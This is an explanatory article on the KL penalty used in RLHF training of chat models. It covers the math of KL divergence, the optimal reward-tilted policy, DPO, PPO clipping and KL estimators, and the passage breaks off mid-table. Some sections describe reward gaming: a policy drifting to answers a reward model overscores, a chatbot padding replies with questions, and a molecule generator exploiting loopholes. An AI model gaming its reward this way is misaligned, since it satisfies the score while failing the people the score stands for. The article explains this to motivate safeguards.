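# The KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback for deployed chat models

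## How a chat model is trained, and what KL divergence measures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Developers collect human judgments about which answers are better, train a second network (the reward model) to predict those judgments, and then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. Most versions also subtract a KL penalty from the score, and this penalty grows as the language model drifts from a frozen earlier copy of itself. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which the mathematicians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951.

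OpenAI used RLHF in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a family of models built on its earlier GPT-3. When it released ChatGPT later that year, it said it had used the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data. Lambert (2025) quotes that announcement in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and reports that, as of 2026, most RLHF implementations still include a KL term.

### From tokens to whole answers

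A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the network takes in the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer ends. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) uses human judgments to train GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

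Multiplying the token probabilities together gives the probability of the whole answer. For a prompt x and an answer y made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. A real answer can run to hundreds of tokens, so any particular answer is extremely improbable. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the long product into a sum.

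The symbol π stands for "policy", the term in reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions. In RLHF the policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over all the answers it could give to a prompt. Training changes the network's weights, which changes these probabilities.

### The three classic steps

Training starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Such a model continues documents and may not answer questions at all. Lambert points out that, given "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because questions often come in lists. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and these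 steps became the standard recipe.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts, and the training set covered about 13,000 prompts. The model then trains on these answers much as it did in pretraining. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to each token of the answer, given the tokens before it. The resulting SFT model already behaves like an assistant.

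Imitation is limited because a demonstration contains one good answer and no information about which of the model's own answers are bad. The second step supplies that information by having people compare answers. Ziegler and colleagues had tried asking for absolute scores but found that people struggled to give consistent ones. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

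The reward model learns from those pairs. It is a language model whose last layer OpenAI replaced with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), the score of answer y to prompt x. Write y⁺ for the answer that the labeler preferred and y⁻ for the one that the labeler rejected. The loss on that pair is:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer. This is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If the preferred answer leads by one point, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it trails by one point, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training pushes the scores of preferred answers up relative to those of rejected ones, and pushes hardest where the current scores put the two in the wrong order. Because the loss depends only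 on the gap, adding ten points to every score would leave it unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0.

The reward model's score, which the next step maximizes, is a noisy estimate of what people want. Ouyang and colleagues tested several reward models, which correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of those made by a held-out group. The labelers agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons, so much of the error probably comes from human disagreement that no model could remove.

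That next step, reinforcement learning, needs prompts but no further human labels. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts from its customers. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model. It receives a prompt and writes an answer, and the reward model scores the answer, which ends the episode. A learning algorithm then raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. In the early pipelines this algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also limits the size of each update.

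### Four networks in the last step

PPO-based RLHF keeps at least four networks in play. *Efficient RLHF* (2023), a paper on PPO's memory costs, describes the most common arrangement:

| Network | Starting point | Do its weights change? | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (or actor) | Copy of the SFT model | Yes | Writes the answers |
| Reference model | Copy of the SFT model | No | Supplies the probabilities against which the penalty measures drift |
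| Reward model | Result of the second step | No | Scores each complete answer |
| Value network (or critic) | Copy of the reward model | Yes | Predicts the reward to expect |

The policy and the reference model are thus identical at the start, so the divergence between them is zero. During training, the policy generates answers, and the reference model only computes how probable each answer would have been before reinforcement learning.

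The value network predicts the score expected for a prompt, so that an answer's actual score can be compared with it. This comparison is needed because a score of 2 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the expected reward includes the KL penalty, so the value network has to predict the score after the penalty is deducted. Some later algorithms, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), don't use a value network. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the expected score.

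Developers vary the details. In the example set-up in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), the reward model and the value network both start from a pretrained model. *Baichuan 2* (2023), a paper on Chinese chat models, lists the same four networks. Its developers trained the value network for 20 steps before they began updating the policy.

The pipeline has grown much more complex since then. Lambert describes recipes with many rounds of training, reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (such as a correct final answer or a passed test), and a final stage that combines the skills of several specialist models into one model. He adds that the makers of the most complex models have not published full details. The three steps therefore describe the first RLHF chat models well, but they describe a commercial assistant in 2026 only roughly.

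### KL divergence, with numbers

For two probability distributions P and Q over the same set of answers, the KL divergence is:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × log( P(y) / Q(y) ), summed over all answers y

The logarithm measures how much more likely an answer is under P than under Q. The sum averages this over all the answers, weighting each by how often P produces it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A single answer can contribute a negative amount, but the total is never negative and is zero only when P and Q are the same.

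If a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, the reference model might give A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. If the reward model scores B higher, training might move the policy to 0.5 for each. The log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's is then log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 for B and log(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 for A. The policy gives each answer half the time, so its KL divergence from the reference is half of 1.61 plus half of −0.59, or 0.51 nats.

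Swapping the two distributions changes the result. The average now runs over the reference model's answers, nine-tenths of which are A, and comes to 0.37 nats. This asymmetry is why KL divergence is not a true distance, although practitioners often speak of "KL distance". It shows most clearly when the policy gives up one answer altogether:

| Policy's probabilities for A and B | KL(policy ‖ reference) | KL(reference ‖ policy) |
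|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 (no change) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.11 | infinite |
| 0 and 1 | 2.30 | infinite |

RLHF penalizes the quantity in the middle column, KL(policy ‖ reference), which the literature often calls the reverse KL. It is averaged over samples from the policy, so the penalty is large for text that the policy produces often and the reference model would rarely have produced, and small for text that the policy has dropped. For example, suppose the reference model gives a certain answer one time in ten. If the policy stops giving that answer, the KL is 0.11 nats. If the policy gives it every time, the KL is 2.30 nats, about twenty times as much.

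The choice is also practical. Nobody can sum over every possible answer to a real prompt, but the policy generates answers throughout training anyway, and an average over those answers estimates the sum. Lambert shows that supervised fine-tuning amounts to minimizing a divergence in the opposite direction, with samples from the human demonstrations.

In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues had the policy write continuations of 24 tokens and steered the divergence towards 8 nats. At that level, a typical continuation is about 3,000 times more likely under the policy than under the reference model, which is an average factor of only about 1.4 per token.

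### Where the penalty came from

The KL penalty is older than chat models. It comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes a reward but is penalized for departing from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, brought it to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a network on 30,000 songs, kept a frozen copy as the prior, and then used reinforcement learning to teach the network rules of melody. A comparison model trained on the music rules alone drifted so far that the frozen copy rated its notes about as probable as random picks from the 38 options. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied KL control to chatbots that learned from users' reactions, such as the sentiment of their replies and the length of the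 conversation. Later in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues, crediting both papers, combined the penalty with a large pretrained language model and a reward model fitted to human comparisons. OpenAI then used the same combination in InstructGPT.

### Why not simply maximize the score?

A reward model's scores are informative for answers like the ones it was trained on. Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT's reward model were between answers from SFT models. As training changes the policy, it writes answers unlike any that a labeler has ranked, and the reward model still scores them. Training the policy until its score stops rising will therefore lead it to answers that the reward model scores too highly.

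The 2019 dialogue experiments are an example of this. One reward was for asking questions. Without KL control, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and filled each reply to the 30-token limit, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?". People who talked to it rated its fluency at 2.36 out of 7, compared with 3.24 for a version with KL control. The experiments are only an analogy for RLHF, because Jaques and colleagues wrote the reward formulas by hand and the chatbot learned from a fixed set of old conversations, which introduces its own errors.

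Another approach is to fix the reward itself. When the *Sequence Tutor* team moved from generating melodies to generating molecules, they noticed that their model could earn reward by repeatedly writing a single nitrogen atom, or by writing a long carbon chain, so they added explicit deductions for both. That works when people can read the reward formula and spot the loophole, but a learned reward model has no such formula to inspect. Developers can also collect new human comparisons on the policy's latest answers, which Ziegler and colleagues found important for summarization, though not for simpler style tasks. This requires more work from labelers throughout training. The KL penalty needs neither a list of loopholes nor new labels, because it ignores quality. An answer that the reference model would almost never give incurs the same deduction whether it is nonsense or a real improvement.

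## What the penalized objective asks for

In the reinforcement learning step, training adjusts the policy to maximize one quantity, averaged over the training prompts:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here π_ref is the reference model, and E[ r(x, y) ] is the average reward-model score of the policy's answers. The KL coefficient β (beta) is the number of reward points the objective subtracts for each nat of divergence from π_ref. At β = 0.1, a policy that has diverged by 10 nats must average at least one more point of reward than π_ref to do as well on the objective.

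The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's answers, so the penalty fits inside the score of each answer. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policy on this adjusted reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The penalty lowers an answer's reward if the policy gives it more often than the reference model would, and raises it if the policy gives it less often. Unlike an ordinary reward, the adjusted reward therefore falls as the policy becomes more likely to give that answer.

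### The policy that maximizes it

The objective has an exact solution, which takes a few lines of algebra. For a single prompt, both terms go into one sum over all possible answers:

J(π) = Σ π(y) × [ r(y) − β × log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Now take out a factor of −β. The reward becomes −r(y)/β, which is the same as −log exp(r(y)/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β × Σ π(y) × log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ] )

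This is almost a KL divergence between π and the quantity in square brackets. The only obstacle is that the bracketed numbers do not add up to 1 over all the answers. Call their sum Z, and divide by it to get a proper distribution, π⋆:

Z = Σ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

π⋆(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Replacing the bracket with Z × π⋆(y) gives:

J(π) = β × log Z − β × KL( π ‖ π⋆ )

Z does not depend on the policy, so training can only change the last term, which is zero at π = π⋆ and negative for any other policy. The objective therefore has exactly one maximum, at π⋆, where its value is β × log Z. This best policy gives each answer the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert calls the result the "reward-tilted reference".

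Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out this derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Fan (2026) reaches the same formula with calculus in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, and his derivation shows why the optimum is stable. At π⋆, every answer has the same adjusted reward. If one answer had a higher adjusted reward than another, shifting some probability towards it would raise the total and lower that answer's adjusted reward until the two were equal.

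The formula is much older than language models. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it to the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution of statistical physics, where β acts as a temperature, and to control theory papers by Hilbert Kappen in 2005 and Emanuel Todorov in 2007. He says researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

### A worked example

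Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives A with probability 0.70, B with 0.25 and C with 0.05, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1 the multipliers are e⁰ = 1, e¹ = 2.72 and e³ = 20.1. The products are 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00, which add up to Z = 2.38. Dividing by Z gives 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42. The table shows the optimum for several values of β:

| | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from the reference (nats) |
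|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |
| β = 5 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 2.74 | 2.37 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

When β is large, the optimal policy is almost the same as the reference model. As β shrinks toward zero, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the answer with the highest score, and with no penalty it gives that answer every time.

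At β = 1, the maximum value of the objective is 1.55 − 0.68 = 0.87. The untrained reference model gets 0.40, because its penalty is zero. A policy that always gives C gets 3.00 − 3.00, or about zero, so at this β always giving the best answer is worse than not training at all. Each policy falls short of the maximum by β times its KL divergence from π⋆, as *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) states in a lemma.

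Dymetman proves that a policy of this form, such as the one in each row, also has the smallest divergence from the reference of any policy with the same average reward. For example, a policy that never gives B and gives C 52% of the time also averages 1.55, but its KL is 1.03 nats instead of 0.68. Sweeping β from high to low therefore traces a curve of the smallest possible divergence at each level of reward, and researchers can compare a real training run with that curve.

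A value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect on π⋆ as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model so that its scores on the reference model's answers had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change π⋆, because it multiplies every product by the same factor, which dividing by Z cancels.

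### Rare and impossible answers

If the reference model gives an answer probability zero, the optimal policy does too, however high the reward. Any policy that could give that answer would have an infinite KL divergence from the reference. The optimum can therefore only reweight answers that the reference model could already give.

In practice a language model gives every token some probability, however small, so almost nothing is strictly impossible. What matters is how much reward it takes to make up for rarity. For any two answers, the formula gives:

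π⋆(y₁) / π⋆(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] × exp( [ r(y₁) − r(y₂) ] / β )

Suppose the reference model makes one answer a million times less likely than another. The natural log of a million is 13.8, so the rare answer's reward must be 13.8 × β points higher for the two to be equally likely under the optimal policy. At β = 1 that is a very large gap for most reward models, but at β = 0.1 it is only 1.4 points. The penalty therefore still allows unusual answers, and if β is small, one that the reward model mistakenly scores highly will become likely.

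There is another obstacle in training that the formula leaves out. The policy learns only from answers it generates, and an answer with a probability of one in a billion will almost never be generated and scored. π⋆ may therefore give high probability to answers that training never finds.

### Three purposes of the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for including the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, and it is part of the definition of their writing-style tasks.

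Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero if the policy always gives the same answer and highest if all answers are equally likely. The penalty contains it as one of two parts:

−β × KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = β × entropy(π) + β × E[ log π_ref(y) ]

The KL penalty can be split into two parts. One is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many answers. The other rewards it for giving answers to which the reference model assigns high probability. Entropy bonuses are common in reinforcement learning, where they stop a policy from settling on one action too early, but this one does not guarantee variety. In the worked example, the entropy of the optimal policy is 1.08 nats at β = 1, higher than the reference model's 0.75, but it drops to 0.42 at β = 0.5. Real models trained with a weak penalty can also lose variety.

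Rafailov and colleagues also justify the penalty on the grounds that the reward model is accurate only on a limited range of responses. On this view, the penalty makes up for the reward model's faults, and a better reward model would need a smaller penalty.

For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues had people compare continuations of passages from books and pick the ones that were most "positive and happy" or, in another task, the most vividly descriptive. The instructions concerned style, and the researchers relied on the KL penalty, which kept the model close to the reference model, to keep the text coherent and on topic. Even a perfect measure of cheerfulness would have given cheerful nonsense a high score. Labelers for chat models usually judge the whole answer, including whether it makes sense, so the penalty's role in keeping text coherent probably matters less there.

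### The reference model as a prior

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue that maximizing reward alone is the wrong objective for a language model, even if the reward is perfect. They argue that adding the KL penalty turns the problem into Bayesian inference.

Korbak and colleagues compare what each objective would produce if training fully succeeded. A reinforcement learning policy is meant to pick the best action, so if one answer has the highest reward, the optimal policy gives that answer every time, as in the last row of the table. The researchers call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from two more familiar problems, poor exploration and a badly specified reward. A policy would still collapse if it had tried every possible answer and its reward captured human preferences exactly. But people want a language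 model to produce a range of answers, so the collapse is a fault in the objective.

In a footnote, they acknowledge the objection that a user may want only the single best output in translation or summarization. They reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that a language model's most likely output is often poor. The objection is stronger for questions that a program can mark right or wrong. Every correct answer to a maths problem might earn a reward of 1, so many different wordings tie for the highest reward. Maximizing reward then rules out wrong answers but doesn't favour any correct answer over another, so it neither forces nor prevents collapse. With a very small KL penalty, the optimal policy would produce the correct answers in the same relative proportions as the reference model.

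With the penalty, the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule. Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution, multiplies the probability of each possibility by how well it fits the evidence, and rescales the results to sum to one. In π⋆, the reference model is the prior, and exp(r(y)/β) measures the fit to the evidence. Korbak and colleagues illustrate this with a reward equal to the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, a text with a 90% chance of being inoffensive keeps nine-tenths of its original weight, and one with a 10% chance keeps a tenth. Rescaling then gives the distribution of texts that the reference model would write, given that they are inoffensive.

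When a reward model is trained on comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores is the log of the odds that a person prefers one to the other. If people prefer one answer three to one, and nobody has rescaled the scores, the optimal policy at β = 1 triples the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. At β = 0.1 it multiplies the ratio by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, as if ten independent groups of people had reported the same preference. A small β therefore gives the reward model's judgments much more weight than the comparisons support.

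The Bayesian reading explains why the penalty measures drift from a language model, since the prior contains everything the model has learned about writing coherent text. It also separates the distribution the developer wants from the method used to get close to it, and reinforcement learning is only one such method. Fan shows that a developer could instead sample answers from the reference model, weight each by exp(r/β), and fine-tune on them with the ordinary supervised loss. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, leave the model's weights unchanged and steer its sampling towards the same kind of target by dropping unpromising partial texts and duplicating promising ones.

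Korbak and colleagues conclude that distribution matching, rather than reward maximization, explains why RLHF works. Their evidence is that reinforcement learning degenerates without the penalty, while methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), adds that RLHF is a special case of distribution matching. The mathematical equivalence is secure. The conclusion that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for the problem is more debatable, because the same objective fits either description and Korbak and colleagues report no new experiments.

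The Bayesian reading gives no obvious way to choose β, because Bayes' rule has no free parameter for how strongly to believe the evidence. Korbak and colleagues set β to 1 in their proof, note that it can be absorbed into the reward, and acknowledge that their view offers limited guidance on choosing such settings. The reading also doesn't explain why reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in one set of published experiments. Fan calls exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood" because no statistical model of the world generates it. Most importantly, a Bayesian update is only as good as its evidence, so if the reward model is wrong about an answer, π⋆ will be wrong about it too.

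In practice, developers choose β by trying several values. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports such a sweep on two open 7-billion-parameter models. Up to a point, weakening the constraint generally improved their scores on AlpacaEval 2, an automated benchmark of chat answers.

### Direct preference optimization

The formula for π⋆ is hard to use directly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

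r(x, y) = β × log( π⋆(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β × log Z(x)

Any policy is therefore optimal for some reward, and one can calculate that reward from how far the policy has raised or lowered each answer's probability. Z is still unknown, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels in the loss for training a reward model, which uses only the difference between two scores. In the worked example at β = 1, the log of the ratio between the optimal policy's probability and the reference model's is 2.13 for C and 0.13 for B. The difference is 2, which equals the gap between their rewards.

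Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this expression into the reward model's loss. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻:

loss = −log σ( β × log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − β × log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ] )

DPO trains the policy directly on the human comparisons. It needs only the policy and the frozen reference model, with no separate reward model, value network or new answers during training. The policy and reference model start out identical, so every implied reward is initially zero. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest changes on pairs that the implied rewards rank in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

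DPO still anchors the policy to the reference model, although its loss has no separate KL penalty. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference before the loss on a pair levels off. However, the equivalence with RLHF holds at the optimum and assumes comparisons that cover all possible answers, while a real dataset covers very few. If the log ratios of both answers in a pair fall by the same amount, the loss stays the same, and the lost probability can go to answers that nobody has compared. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO performance that typically rises and then falls as the divergence from the reference grows. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues that the KL anchor is too weak to prevent this decline when the data leave gaps.

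### Real training stops short of the optimum

These results describe the policy that training would reach if it fully succeeded. Ziegler and colleagues measured how close PPO came to this optimum, using a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and a known reward, a classifier's rating of how positive a text was. They estimated the optimum by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting them by exp(r/β). After PPO training on 2 million continuations, the number used in their main experiments, they found a "significant gap from optimality". Much longer training largely closed the gap. They could make this comparison only at low KL divergences, because at high ones the continuations that dominate π⋆ are too rare in samples from the reference model.

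Runs with the same β but different random seeds have sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. The optimum for a given β is unique, so at least some of those runs can't have reached it. The final policy therefore depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and chance, as well as on β.

Rafailov and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they compared DPO with PPO. In 22 runs with different settings, they trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, again with a classifier as the true reward. DPO got more reward than PPO at every level of KL, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Since both methods aim at the same family of optimal policies, the PPO runs must have fallen short of those policies. The test used one small model and one simple task, so the size of the gap may not carry over to larger models.

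Part of the shortfall could come from the network, which uses the same weights for all prompts and may be unable to represent π⋆ exactly for each one. But Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that training can stall even without this limitation. They study REINFORCE, the basic algorithm on which PPO and GRPO build, in a case with one prompt, a separate adjustable score for each answer, and no sampling noise. The number of steps needed to get close to the maximum reward can grow exponentially as the required precision increases, even though the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six.

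Each update changes an answer's score in proportion to how often the policy already gives that answer, so a fairly good answer that is already common can gain probability faster than the best one and crowd it out. The average reward keeps rising while the best answer becomes extremely rare. Progress then nearly stops because the policy hardly ever gives the answer it would need to learn from.

A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent this. If β is small enough for π⋆ to earn close to the maximum reward, the penalty pulls the policy back only after the best answer has almost vanished. A larger β would keep the policy near its starting point but leave π⋆ itself well short of that reward. Huang and colleagues constructed this example as a worst case. They expect similar stalls in real training because the example is so simple, but the theorem does not establish how common such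 stalls are.

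## How the penalty is computed during training

### One training step

A training step starts with a batch of prompts. The policy writes an answer to each prompt one token at a time, and the software stores the probability that the policy gave to each token it drew. The reference model then processes the finished answer and computes the probability it would have given to those same tokens. The log-ratio of the answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so developers can deduct the penalty token by token:

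reward at token t = −β × log( π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ), plus r(x, y) if t is the last token

The reward model only scores complete answers, so its score arrives with the last token. Here is a four-token answer that the reward model scores at 1.2, with β = 0.1:

| Token | Policy's probability | Reference's probability | Log-ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | −0.07 |
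| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.69 | +0.07 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 1.2 − 0.07 = 1.13 |

The token rewards add up to 1.13, which is the reward model's score minus β times the log-ratio for the whole answer. The third token gets a small bonus because the policy assigns it a lower probability than the reference model does.

PPO then calculates an advantage for each token. In the simplest version, this is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the answer, minus the value network's prediction of that sum. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. Because the sum includes later rewards, the KL deductions on later tokens also reduce the advantage of an early token that leads to text with low probability under the reference model.

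### PPO's clipping is a separate limit

PPO also limits how far the policy moves, but it measures from the policy that generated the current batch of answers, not from the reference model. Generating answers is slow, so developers usually make several updates on each batch; Ziegler and colleagues made four. For each token, PPO divides its current probability by its probability when the answer was generated. Once this ratio leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε in the direction that the advantage favours, moving it further no longer improves the objective.

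With ε = 0.2, a token can gain roughly 20% in probability per batch. The next batch comes from the updated policy, so the gains compound. A token that starts at a probability of 0.01 could reach 0.38 after 20 batches, 38 times its probability under the reference model, even though every step stays within the clipping range. Only the KL penalty measures that accumulated drift, which is 3.6 nats for this token.

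The two limits can also conflict, because an update has to stay close to both the current policy and the reference model, which move apart as training goes on. To address this, He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, replaced the single KL penalty with two, one towards each model. This is equivalent to one penalty towards a weighted blend of the two models. On one helpfulness task, standard PPO's answers beat the starting model's 80.9% of the time, compared with 90.4% for training with both penalties and clipping. Another language model judged the answers, using 1,000 samples.

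### Why KL has to be estimated

Computing the KL divergence exactly over whole responses is infeasible, because the sum has a term for every possible response, and GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10¹¹³ continuations of just 24 tokens. An exact sum at a single position is feasible, since it has one term for each token in the vocabulary. But computing it at every position requires both models' full distributions. For a 1,000-token answer, that is about 50 million probabilities per model, instead of 1,000 for the answer's own tokens.

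Developers therefore estimate the divergence from the tokens that the policy actually drew. John Schulman, who led the development of PPO, compared three ways to do this in a blog post that became the standard reference, *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020). Write ρ for the reference model's probability divided by the policy's:

k1 = −log ρ

k2 = ½ × (log ρ)²

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

The log-ratio in the training step above is k1. Two tokens from that example give:

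| Policy | Reference | ρ | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | −0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many samples equals the true value. k1 is unbiased because KL is defined as the average log-ratio. k3 is also unbiased because the term it adds, ρ − 1, averages zero. ρ averages 1 because multiplying each ρ by the policy's probability gives the reference model's probability, and those probabilities sum to 1.

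In the earlier two-answer example, the reference model's probabilities for A and B are 0.9 and 0.1, the policy's are both 0.5, and the KL is 0.51 nats. The value of k3 is 0.21 for A and 0.81 for B, which averages 0.51. The values of k2 are 0.17 and 1.30, and their average of 0.73 is too high.

k2 and k3 are attractive because they are less noisy than k1. A KL divergence is never negative, but individual values of k1 often are, and the positive and negative values largely cancel when averaged. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) notes that even the average of k1 over a sample can be negative. Schulman measured the noise using pairs of normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3. Estimating the KL to within about 10% would therefore take about 40,000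 samples with k1 and 200 with k3. At a true KL of 0.5, k1 and k3 were nearly equally noisy, with standard deviations of 2 and 1.7 times the true value, while k2 was off by 25% on average. Schulman concluded that k3 looked like a strictly better estimator.

That conclusion depends on the two distributions being fairly similar. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, point out that k3 can have infinite variance when the distributions' tails differ. The cause is ρ, which becomes very large for a token that is likely under the reference model but very unlikely under the policy. If the policy assigns a token a probability of 0.001 and the reference model assigns it 0.5, k1 is −6.2 and k3 is 493.

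### In the reward or in the loss

InstructGPT's training put k1 in the reward, as in the four-token example. The software treats each deduction as a fixed number, like the reward model's score, and the learning algorithm handles the two together. GRPO, as DeepSeek introduced it in 2024, instead puts k3 in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The penalty is then a separate term that the software differentiates directly with respect to the network's weights.

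A β of 0.1 in GRPO is not equivalent to a β of 0.1 in PPO, because GRPO keeps the penalty separate from the reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and, in its original version, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, but it doesn't rescale the penalty. With that division, doubling every reward leaves the balance between reward and penalty unchanged, whereas it halves the penalty's relative weight when the penalty is subtracted from the reward, as in PPO.

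The placement also affects how the penalty is distributed across tokens. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that a loss made of separate token penalties omits part of the gradient, because it accounts for each token's own log-ratio but not for that token's influence on later tokens. A penalty in the reward includes this influence, because each token's advantage reflects the penalties on later tokens.

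### Why a good estimate can give a wrong gradient

GRPO uses k3 because it is an unbiased, low-noise estimate of the KL. But a penalty in the loss affects training only through its gradient, which describes how small changes to the weights would raise or lower the penalty, and an unbiased estimate of the KL does not guarantee an unbiased gradient.

The reason is that KL is an average over the policy's own answers. A change in the weights alters the number attached to each answer, and it also alters how often the policy gives each answer. The full gradient has a part for each effect, where k is any unbiased estimator and ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights:

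∇KL = E[ ∇k ] + E[ k × ∇log π(y) ]

When the estimator k is in the loss, the software differentiates k for answers it has already sampled, so it computes only E[ ∇k ]. When k is in the reward, the software computes only E[ k × ∇log π(y) ].

For k1, E[ ∇k ] is always zero. The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of log π(y) − log π_ref(y) is the gradient of log π(y), which averages to zero over the policy's samples because the policy's probabilities sum to 1. Putting k1 in the loss therefore adds noise but doesn't, on average, pull the policy toward the reference model. To get the full gradient of the KL penalty, k1 has to go in the reward.

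The two-answer example shows the size of the errors. Let one adjustable number θ set the policy's log-odds of B against A. With both answers at 0.5, raising θ slightly increases the log-probability of B at a rate of 0.5 and decreases that of A at the same rate. The average gradients are:

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient with respect to θ |
|---|---|
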